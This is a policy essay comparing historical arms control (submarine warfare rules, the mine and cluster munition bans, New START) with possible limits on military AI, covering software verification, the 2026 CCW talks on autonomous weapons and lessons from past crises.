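Under the old law of the sea, a warship had to warn a merchant ship before attacking and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. Surface ships could do this, but a submarine that surfaced to give a warning lost its concealment, was easy to ram and had no room for another crew. German submarines mostly followed the rules at the start of the First World War. But Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and in January 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare.

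The naval powers then reaffirmed the same rules in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war in 1939, Hitler ordered his navy to obey them. Within weeks Germany was making exceptions, partly because any merchant ship with a radio could report a submarine's position to British warships. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

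The limits on bombing lasted a little longer. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany bombed Warsaw anyway, arguing that the city had defences, and Poland could do little to retaliate. Britain and Germany showed each other some restraint for almost a year, though both widened their targets from ships to military sites on land. British bombing was so inaccurate that it often hit cities at random. On 24 August 1940 several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain responded by bombing Berlin, and Hitler then ordered attacks on British cities.

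Neither government had decided that bombing cities was in its interest. Permitted and forbidden bombing differed in degree, and staying within the limit depended on tired crews finding a factory in the dark. Gas stayed in depots under central control, so a navigation error could not start a gas war.

### Mines and cluster munitions

Sometimes most states want a ban but a few powerful ones do not. The CCW's 1980 rules allowed anti-personnel mines near towns if armies marked the minefields or placed them close to a military target. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Because the CCW decides by consensus, any member could block a ban, and only 14 states supported one at its 1995 conference. Canada therefore invited campaigners and sympathetic governments to negotiate separately, and in December 1997, 122 states signed a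 treaty in Ottawa that banned the mines completely.

Norway began a similar process in 2007 for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that often don't explode until a civilian disturbs them. Wan and colleagues identify four differences from the CCW: the states agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed voting and included civil society groups. Ninety-four states signed the resulting convention in Oslo in 2008.

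Both treaties begin with a simple prohibition and put the exceptions in the definitions. The cluster ban, for instance, exempts a munition with fewer than ten submunitions if each weighs more than four kilograms, detects and attacks a single target, and can disable itself. This exemption favours submunitions that find their own targets, an early form of autonomy that many campaigners now want to restrict.

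The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Talks on autonomous weapons also take place in the CCW, so supporters of limits face the same choice between a forum that includes the main military powers and one that can reach a decision.

### Treaties in retreat

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, have left the mine ban treaty. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Under the treaty, a country at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine has declared the treaty "suspended". Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension.

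The group that monitors the landmine ban says the treaty is facing its "greatest test" (CTV News, *Landmine ban treaty facing 'greatest test'*, 2026). It counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants of war in 2025, the most since 2020. Withdrawals from the treaty do not explain that figure, because none took effect before the last days of 2025. The ban on cluster munitions is also under strain. Lithuania left it in 2025, and Yusupov describes new threats of procurement and proliferation in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026).

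The five states left the treaty after Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines more militarily valuable to them. Russia had never joined, so its neighbours' withdrawal did not free it from any commitment to limit its own use of mines.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, failed for other reasons. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and provided for inspections, which stopped in 2020. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Moscow had offered to keep observing its limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "useful but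 woefully insufficient" and notes that no negotiations on limits have begun. Even a two-party agreement can lapse if one party comes to think that a third state matters as much as the other party.

States have concluded few arms control agreements with independent verification since the 1990s. Wan and colleagues classified 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. By their count, states concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. An agreement without oversight can still work, as the laser ban does, but negotiators of an AI treaty would have few recent examples of independent verification to draw on.

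### How limits on AI compare

A ban on all military AI would meet almost none of the conditions. Scharre and Lamberth say it would be like states promising in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrial technology. But states did limit particular industrial weapons, such as poison gas and exploding bullets, and they could limit particular uses of AI. The ratings in this table are rough judgments.

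| Possible limit | Military value given up | Clear line? | Can rivals check it? | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Little | Yes | Hardly | Nine |
| No autonomous weapons designed to attack people | Considerable, and growing | Fairly | Partly, from victims and wreckage | Dozens |
| Human approval of every attack | High under jamming, low for fixed targets | On paper, though approval can be a formality | Hardly | Dozens |
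| Minimum time to review each target that software proposes | Moderate, because armies could strike fewer targets | Yes, if the rule gives a number of minutes | Only from the army's own records | Few at first, more as the software spreads |

The limit on nuclear launch has the best prospects. Like the laser ban, it would be hard to verify but easy to keep, since no government is known to want a machine to decide on a launch. A rule requiring human approval of every attack is more like the submarine rules. A drone whose radio link is jammed can obey it only by giving up the attack, much as a submarine could obey the law of the sea only by surfacing.

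Standards such as "appropriate" human judgment have the same weakness as the bombing rules because they are also a matter of degree. If an autonomous drone hit a hospital by mistake, the other side might think the attack was deliberate and drop its own restraint, as happened after the bombs fell on London. A ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people would be clearer, and states would give up less because ships could still shoot down missiles automatically. But soldiers on foot are among the main targets in Ukraine, so an army short of drone pilots would give up a real military advantage by obeying the ban.

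Public horror at poison gas helped get it banned, but horror may do less to bring about a treaty on AI weapons, because an autonomous drone causes the same wounds as a piloted one. Scharre and Lamberth add that a reputation for superhuman precision could make AI weapons seem less dangerous than they are. The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions succeeded by drawing attention to civilian victims. A similar campaign against AI weapons would be harder because outsiders often cannot tell whether software chose the target.

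### Why software defeats inspection

Nuclear missile inspectors rely on physical differences between weapons. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile, which carried three warheads, from a permitted one with a single warhead. Software gives off nothing comparable, so physical measurements of a drone would not show whether it waits for human approval.

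Suppose a treaty bans drones that select their own targets, and a state secretly loads forbidden software on 50 of its 1,000 drones. Inspectors who examine the software on 60 drones chosen at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one violation. Similar odds would strongly deter cheating with missiles, which can't be rebuilt in a few hours. But if the state has six hours' notice and needs one hour to restore the permitted software, the inspectors' chance of finding a violation falls to zero. The state could also wait until the inspectors had left and load the forbidden software on all 1,000 drones that night.

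Letting inspectors read a weapon's code to verify compliance may also show an enemy how to deceive the weapon. Researchers are working on ways to verify a program's behaviour without revealing the program, but these would not detect an update made the next day. Scharre and Lamberth therefore consider inspections a weak solution unless states find a way to monitor software continuously or build the restriction into the hardware.

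A hardware restriction could resemble the coded locks on nuclear weapons. A drone's warhead would not arm until its circuits received an operator's signal for that attack. Removing the lock would take physical work on every drone, which is slower than a software update and easier to discover. But jamming the signal would make the drone useless, so the states most interested in autonomy would be the least likely to fit the lock.

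### Logs, shared tests and visible limits

A tamper-evident log is a record that nobody can secretly rewrite. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short fingerprint and gives a completely different one if a single character changes. Each entry might contain the software version, the target and the time of the officer's approval. The system then combines the entry with the previous fingerprint to make a new one:

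*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If the army sends the latest fingerprint to a rival or the UN every evening, it can keep the entries secret. After a disputed strike, it discloses that day's entries, and outsiders recalculate the fingerprint. If anyone has altered an entry since the army sent the original fingerprint, the two will not match.

The method shows that nobody has changed the log, but not that the log was accurate or complete. An army could fly drones that keep no log, and an approval that took two seconds would still appear valid. Logs would help most with decision-support systems at headquarters, where the timestamps of thousands of approvals would show how long reviewers spent on each target.

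Arms control has little experience with using digital logs for verification. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) discusses activity logs on AI chips that inspectors could analyse, and gives the tamper-evident seals on nuclear material as the nearest precedent. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, suggests that similar digital ledgers could provide an audit trail for states' reports on biological weapons, but found that nobody had used them for this.

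Even without a treaty, states could also disclose how they test their weapons or invite foreign officers to a trial. *Verification Without a Treaty* (Patton and Podvig, 2025) calls this general approach demonstrative verification. Exaggerated fears of a rival's weapons encourage governments to drop human approval for their own, and shared tests could correct those fears. But a trial shows only how one version behaved under conditions its owner chose. Armies would be reluctant to reveal failures that an enemy could exploit, so they might disclose the number and type of tests and keep the results secret.

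Other limits concern things outsiders can observe. Suppose a treaty allows autonomous attacks only on military vehicles, outside towns and within 30 minutes of launch. Investigators can establish what a drone hit and where, and estimate its maximum flight time from the battery in the wreckage. At 100 km/h, a drone with a 30-minute battery cannot hit anything more than 50 km from its launch point, whatever its software does. The rule on targets is the hardest to check. If a drone hits a bus, investigators may be unable to tell whether it was programmed to attack buses or mistook one for an army truck, though they could learn more from a dozen such attacks.

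Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* also recommends restricting how armies behave and use their weapons. Such restrictions need care, because the failed rules on submarines and bombing were of this kind. Limits on duration have an advantage because engineers can build a short flight time into a weapon before a war, when nobody is under pressure to break the rule.

The easiest rule to verify would apply to weapons regardless of their software. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that states worried about swarms hunting people could ban all small armed drones, whatever their level of autonomy, just as Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missiles, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. It is hard to imagine Ukraine or Russia accepting such a ban now.

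Limits on computing power are another option. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that efforts to detect misuse have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and evades monitoring. Such limits might work for large models that need a data centre, but not for models that run on minicomputers as cheap as the one in the Molniya drone.

### Are unverified rules worth having?

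Some critics think arms control for AI would do more harm than good. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while the rule of law would make the United States comply. They also argue that inspectors would have nothing to look at, since the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email. (They acknowledge that the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) Dodge and Hochberg cite the strategist Colin Gray, who believed that meaningful limits between such adversaries are politically impossible.

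The Soviet germ programme supports their warning about cheating. Their argument about inspection is strong against a treaty on AI in general, but weaker against limits on particular weapons. Chemistry is also a general-purpose science, and states banned chemical weapons without banning chemistry. Gray's view is hard to reconcile with the treaty that restricted American and Soviet missile defences from 1972 until the United States withdrew in 2002.

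How much verification a rule needs depends on what a state would gain by cheating. Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *L* the loss if other states discover it and respond, and *p* the probability that they do. Cheating is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. If *L* is 10 and *G* is 1, a chance of discovery above 10% is enough to deter cheating. If *G* is 8, the chance has to be above 80%. The laser ban can therefore survive without inspectors, and a ban on automated nuclear launch might too. A ban on autonomous drones at a heavily jammed front would need a higher chance of detection than anyone knows how to provide.

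Partial rules have changed how some states behave. Members of the mine ban have destroyed more than 53 million mines. The United States never joined, but in 2014 it pledged not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, and it changed its policy on cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues argue that the ban on cluster munitions has damaged the reputation of those who still use them. However, many members of these bans gave up weapons they did not expect to need. American restraint weakened when the need returned, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

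Finland is a more telling case because it had a long border with Russia and a clear use for mines. It joined the mine ban treaty in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, although Russia had not joined and there were no inspections. The treaty changed a threatened country's behavior for more than a decade, but Finland decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine.

Limits on military AI could have a similar effect in peacetime, by influencing which weapons armies buy and how they train. Scharre and Lamberth think restraint in the world wars might have been easier if armies had not already owned the forbidden weapons when the fighting began. This argument is weaker for software. Finland has to make or buy new mines before it can lay them, whereas an army that had given up autonomous targeting might only need to update its existing drones.

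## Treaty talks and voluntary declarations on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2013 without agreeing on a treaty. The talks take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 members decide by consensus. In November 2026 the members gave themselves two more years to write a document and left open whether it will be legally binding.

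### From expert meetings to a draft text

CCW members held one informal meeting a year from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met regularly since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At a session in April 2018, the vast majority of the 82 countries present proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement that November, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups.

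In 2019, the members instead adopted eleven guiding principles. Among other things, these affirm that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people stay responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review the legality of new weapons. The United States, Russia and China all accepted the principles but gave up little by doing so, because the principles mostly restate existing duties and do not specify how much control a person must have over an attack.

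The group's mandate then advanced very slowly. In 2021, according to a United Nations document, the members asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called that year's decisions "missed opportunities". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a draft protocol submitted in 2023 by fourteen delegations, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines. But in the next mandate the members asked only for "a set of elements of an instrument", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected these elements in a "rolling text", and the group adopted the final version on 4 September 2026.

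According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, the experts agreed that states should use autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command. States should also limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, be able to stop the weapon where feasible, and guard against automation bias. The ICRC objected that the experts had confirmed general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to prohibit.

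The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target and the timing. That exclusion covers most drones with terminal guidance, and targeting software such as Maven when an officer approves each strike. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia is harder to classify, because its operators chose a petrol station but left the software to find the propane tanks.

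### Prohibit some weapons and regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want it to have two tiers, prohibiting certain autonomous weapons and allowing the others under conditions. The UN and the ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people, according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2022) proposed prohibiting weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, and requiring states to keep meaningful control over everything else.

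Applied to some simple cases, the UN and ICRC version would probably work like this:

| Weapon | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Drone that keeps learning after launch, so nobody can tell what it will attack | Prohibited as unpredictable |
| Border gun that fires by itself at anyone who approaches | Prohibited because it targets people |
| Drone that searches a set area for tanks | Allowed, with limits on area, duration and targets |
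| Ship's gun that fires automatically at missiles | Allowed, with supervision and a way to stop it |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | Outside the treaty |

Neither prohibition is perfectly precise. Predictability is a matter of degree, and a drone that targets army trucks also kills the soldiers inside them. Such a drone would probably be legal because it uses its sensors to find vehicles, so an army could get around the second prohibition by programming its drones to attack any vehicle likely to have people in it. But that prohibition would still rule out drones like those in the reported Bakhmut attack.

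### Is existing law enough?

Russia contends that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, Jurist reports. The argument has some force, because an army may not use a weapon it cannot direct at a military target and must avoid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, whether a soldier or a program selects the target. On this view, unpredictable weapons are largely illegal already, and a treaty would repeat the rule in language that technology might soon make obsolete.

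The United States made a related case in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which 日本時事新聞 describes. It argued that nobody had demonstrated a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the risk to civilians. It preferred a non-binding document because states could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification.

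Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. That reply is vague, and considering the two proposed prohibitions separately makes the disagreement clearer. Existing law already covers much of what a ban on unpredictable weapons would cover, though a treaty could specify what tests an army must run before it relies on one. But existing law does not prohibit a machine from targeting people. Suppose a drone could distinguish soldiers from civilians as well as a trained infantryman does, and a commander sent it over a trench line where no civilians remained. The attack could well be lawful today, but the treaty would forbid it.

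Whether existing law is sufficient therefore depends partly on whether such an attack would be wrong. An ICRC expert objects that these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", but a government that cares only about how many civilians die might see no problem. A practical objection to relying on existing law is that each state reviews the legality of its own weapons and rarely publishes the results. A treaty would not automatically change that, but it could require states to exchange information about their reviews.

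### Where governments stand

The number of states that want a treaty depends on how support is defined. In September 2025, 42 states said the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW members, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure, but Jurist describes these as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a treaty.

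Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the CCW to write a protocol within a year, with 25 days of meetings. The United States instead proposed a five-year mandate, with ten days of meetings a year and a first version of a non-binding document by the end of 2029.

China's position is less clear than either of these. In April 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them, and its 2022 definition of unacceptable weapons covers almost no weapons that an army would want. China has said it could support a binding agreement when conditions are ripe, which commits it to very little. India considers a treaty premature and wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where it has a veto. Israel says existing law is adequate.

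Ukraine has supported voluntary declarations on military AI but has not been a leading advocate of a treaty. A ban would immediately limit the weapons its army could use, and Russia could refuse to join.

### The last night in Geneva

The UN and the ICRC had said that the Review Conference of 16 to 21 November offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules (ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*). Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and the members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They met informally all week and could not formally review the convention, which was the conference's purpose.

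They could still decide what the expert group should do next. A proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 had the support of a clear majority early in the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it changed:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
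| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol, then one without that presumption |
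| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Few delegates seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework with five protocols. The head of Russia's delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not authorised him to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Russia also objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase for the two tiers.

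Løvold favours a treaty, and these meetings took place behind closed doors. But in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, gives much the same account of the final changes. According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted final document also omits the word "negotiate". The document records that members failed to adopt an agenda but not who objected or why, so the claim that Russia insisted on particular words depends on the accounts of people who followed the talks.

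The consensus rule favoured the states that had least to lose if the conference failed. The expert group's mandate was about to run out. Without a new one, supporters of a treaty would have lost the only forum where they discuss these weapons with all the main military powers, while Russia would have kept the existing law it says it prefers. Each time Russia refused, supporters had to choose between a weaker text and none. They could have let the conference fail and started treaty talks elsewhere, but by Friday night few delegations were likely to have instructions to do that.

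### What the members agreed

The expert group must now write an instrument, "without prejudging its nature", that explains how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs codifying or developing. It will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028. In that report, the group must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. The group works by consensus, so any state that opposes a protocol can block that recommendation. CCW members will also need consensus to adopt a protocol.

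The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may matter less than it seemed to at the time. In 2019 the General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty, though that mandate named a convention as the goal. The loss of "protocol" was more serious because nothing in the new mandate commits the members to binding rules. Without "prohibitions and restrictions", nothing commits them to a first tier either.

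Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward". This is partly true compared with earlier mandates. The group was to produce "possible measures" in 2021 and "elements" in 2023. It is now to produce a whole instrument, in much less time than the United States had proposed. However, it will meet for only 20 days over two years, fewer than the seven states wanted in a single year. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called it "an empty agreement" that would drag out the discussion for years. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate", though it considered the large majority in favour of negotiations to be a strong signal.

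The agreement also gives supporters a reason to wait. Rauf expects any decision to negotiate elsewhere to depend on what the CCW achieves in 2027 and 2028. If the group produces a respectable but non-binding text, governments may be harder to persuade to start again in another forum than if the conference had collapsed.

### Ways around a veto

Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of members can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, and any state may attend. Stop Killer Robots (2026) puts the majority at 65, fewer than the 70 members that had declared support for negotiations by September. Supporters may therefore already have enough votes to call a conference. But Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt a protocol "in the same manner" as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. An opponent could attend and claim a veto, which would lead to considerable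 legal dispute. Some of the 70 may also support negotiations only if the major powers take part.

The General Assembly has 193 members and decides by majority. Austria and 43 co-sponsors put forward its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and 164 states supported it, according to the ICRC. Another resolution received 156 votes in 2025. The Assembly also held two days of consultations in New York in May 2025, and at least 96 states took part (Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025)). Some of them do not attend the expert group in Geneva.

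On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The United States had voted for the 2023 resolution and India against it. An "instrument" can be non-binding, so states could vote for the 2026 text without supporting a treaty. This helps explain why 163 states voted for it when the campaign counted only 98 as supporters of binding rules. The Assembly could also convene a treaty conference by majority vote.

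The UN General Assembly can act quickly, as it did on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates weapons exports. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. However, they had a finished treaty to vote on, while supporters of rules on autonomous weapons have a set of elements from which their opponents have removed most of the prohibitions.

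States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as willing states did for mines and cluster munitions. Governments have already held conferences on autonomous weapons in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, Manila, Vienna and Freetown, so a separate process could draw on an existing network of officials. It still lacks a country prepared to set a date and invite the others, as Canada did for mines and Norway did for cluster munitions.

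### Voluntary declarations

Declarations can avoid vetoes because each state decides whether to endorse them. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states, not including Russia or China, had endorsed by late 2024. Endorsing states promise to test military AI throughout its life, train its users to understand its limits and the risk of automation bias, and keep the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

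The declaration covers all military AI, including the decision-support systems that the CCW talks mostly leave out. If armies took its promise about automation bias seriously, that could improve more strikes than banning weapons that are still rare. But no outsider checks whether armies keep the promise, and the declaration sets no minimum for human control. It also dates from the Biden administration, and the US government's more recent emphasis on speed raises doubts about how much the declaration influences American practice.

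In the same month, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, in The Hague. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. A similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration. They included Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The drop suggests that voluntary promises, like treaties, lose signatories as they become more demanding. It does not prove that governments care less about the subject, because the later texts were more specific, which may have put some states off.

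The newest proposal came from Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, who called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. None of these themes is specific to weapons, although disclosing incidents would be as useful for targeting software as for any other software.

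The G20 includes the United States, Russia, China and India, whose absence weakens most of the alternatives. But it also normally works by consensus, and its statements are not binding. If Britain wants a rule on military AI in the compact, it will need agreement from the same governments that spent a week in Geneva disagreeing about the word "negotiate". It could more easily get them all to accept a sentence that mentions human control without defining it.

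### A treaty without the main military powers

A treaty binds only the states that join it, which gives some countries a strong reason to stay out. Japan told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules rather than legally binding ones, and that states with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 finds this reasonable, because a treaty without Russia, China and North Korea would bind Japan and leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. New Zealand and Brazil have less to fear from their neighbours' drones and could join at little risk. The first members would therefore mostly be states that were unlikely to use the prohibited weapons anyway.

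The ban on blinding lasers, which supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite (e.g. ICRC 2026), is a poor precedent for acting without the major powers, because the United States, Russia and China all joined it. The mine ban, which none of the three joined, is a closer comparison, and several members left it once they felt threatened.

A treaty among smaller military powers could still affect the arms market. Suppose a company sells 10,000 drones a year, 4,000 of them to members of a treaty that bans buying drones designed to attack people without approval. Building one model that requires an operator's signal may be cheaper than building two, so customers outside the treaty would get it too. But if the requirement is only a software setting, the company could switch it off for anyone who asked. The treaty would have more influence if it required a physical lock, and more still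 if countries that make drone components joined. Even then, some parts would get through, as the American minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia drone did.

Allies would also have to decide what treaty members may do in joint operations with non-members. If Belgium joined and the United States did not, for example, they would have to decide whether a Belgian officer could supply the coordinates for an American autonomous attack. The cluster munitions treaty allows its members to fight alongside states that still use the weapon, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar clause to attract NATO countries. The clause would reduce the treaty's effect on the armies best able to build these weapons.

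States that reject a treaty at first sometimes join later. China abstained in the 2013 vote on the Arms Trade Treaty and joined in 2020, but the United States signed it and then announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also supply a definition that courts, journalists and arms buyers use even when a state has not signed. Neither effect would do much for soldiers in Ukraine, because both sides in the war have urgent reasons not to join.

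Leaving the CCW would at least let supporters of a treaty widen its scope. The expert group's mandate covers only lethal autonomous weapons, but a separate treaty could also require armies to record how long officers spend reviewing targets that software recommends. That requirement would address a loss of human control that is already widespread. European governments would find it harder to accept than a ban on weapons they do not own, since NATO has bought Maven for its headquarters.

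## When crises lead to reform and when they do not

After a disaster, governments sometimes accept limits they had previously rejected. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland examined when this happens by studying how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents affected American policy. Birkland calls such disasters focusing events. They are sudden and fairly rare, they do harm or show that worse harm is possible, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. They draw attention to a problem, but the attention often fades before anyone changes a law.

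In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon found that policy changes when people recognise a problem, experts have a worked-out proposal, and politicians want to act, all at the same time. The proposal is usually older than the disaster, and its supporters have been waiting for an event that makes it seem necessary. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, and it passed a law the following year.

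For military AI, this suggests that a disaster will lead to limits only if people agree on its cause, someone has already worked out a suitable limit, and those with the power to impose it want to. The theory is easier to apply after a reform than before one, because one can usually find an earlier proposal that fits. Comparing crises that led to reform with crises that did not helps guard against this problem.

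### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Their leaders had no quick way to talk. American staff needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long letter from Nikita Khrushchev, and towards the end of the crisis he had Radio Moscow broadcast his replies to save time.

Both governments could agree that this was dangerous, and both had already raised the idea of a rapid link at disarmament talks. In June 1963 they agreed to set up the hotline, a teleprinter connection between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty left those tests legal.

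The Cuban missile crisis frightened both leaders, and each could commit his own government to reforms. But the reforms required little sacrifice, since both countries went on testing underground and neither gave up a weapon. Soviet leaders also concluded that they had been forced to back down because they had fewer missiles, and they built many more over the following years. They had already planned part of that expansion, so it is hard to know how much of it the crisis caused.

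### Able Archer, 1983

During the Able Archer 83 exercise in November 1983, NATO staff practised the procedures for going from conventional to nuclear war. The Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The US president's intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow on "a hair trigger".

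Some historians credit this scare with changing President Reagan's outlook. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of an attack that Washington ought to reassure them, and in January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech. But other influences may explain the change. In the weeks before the exercise, Reagan had watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and received a briefing on America's own war plan. His secretary of state had been urging talks since early 1983. Much of the intelligence about Soviet fears reached Washington only in 1984. The historian Simon Miles doubts there was a serious scare, arguing that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

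Even if the exercise changed Reagan's mind, it was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because the public knew almost nothing about it for years. The same is true of Petrov's false alarm two months earlier. Armed forces may also classify their worst AI accidents, in which case only a few officials could learn from them.

### The stock market crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. Trading programs had reacted to each other's sales faster than people could intervene. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, approved a rule to stop trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10% within five minutes.

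The cause was still in dispute. The official report, published that September, emphasised a single large automated sale, and in 2015 prosecutors accused a London trader of contributing to the fall with fake orders. The dispute mattered little, because a pause in trading gives people time to think, whatever started the fall. A reform can therefore go ahead without agreement on the cause if it works for all the likely causes.

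The SEC also had advantages that arms negotiators lack. Exchanges had been using market-wide halts since the crash of 1987, so the idea was familiar. The SEC also had authority over every US stock exchange, so traders lost nothing to competitors during a halt because everyone had to stop. No institution has that authority over the world's armies, but a defence minister has it over their own country's army, so a crisis can change national rules more easily than international ones.

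### USS *Stark*, 1987

Some crises make dangerous practices more common. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the jet but did not fire at it, and the ship's automatic Phalanx gun was on standby.

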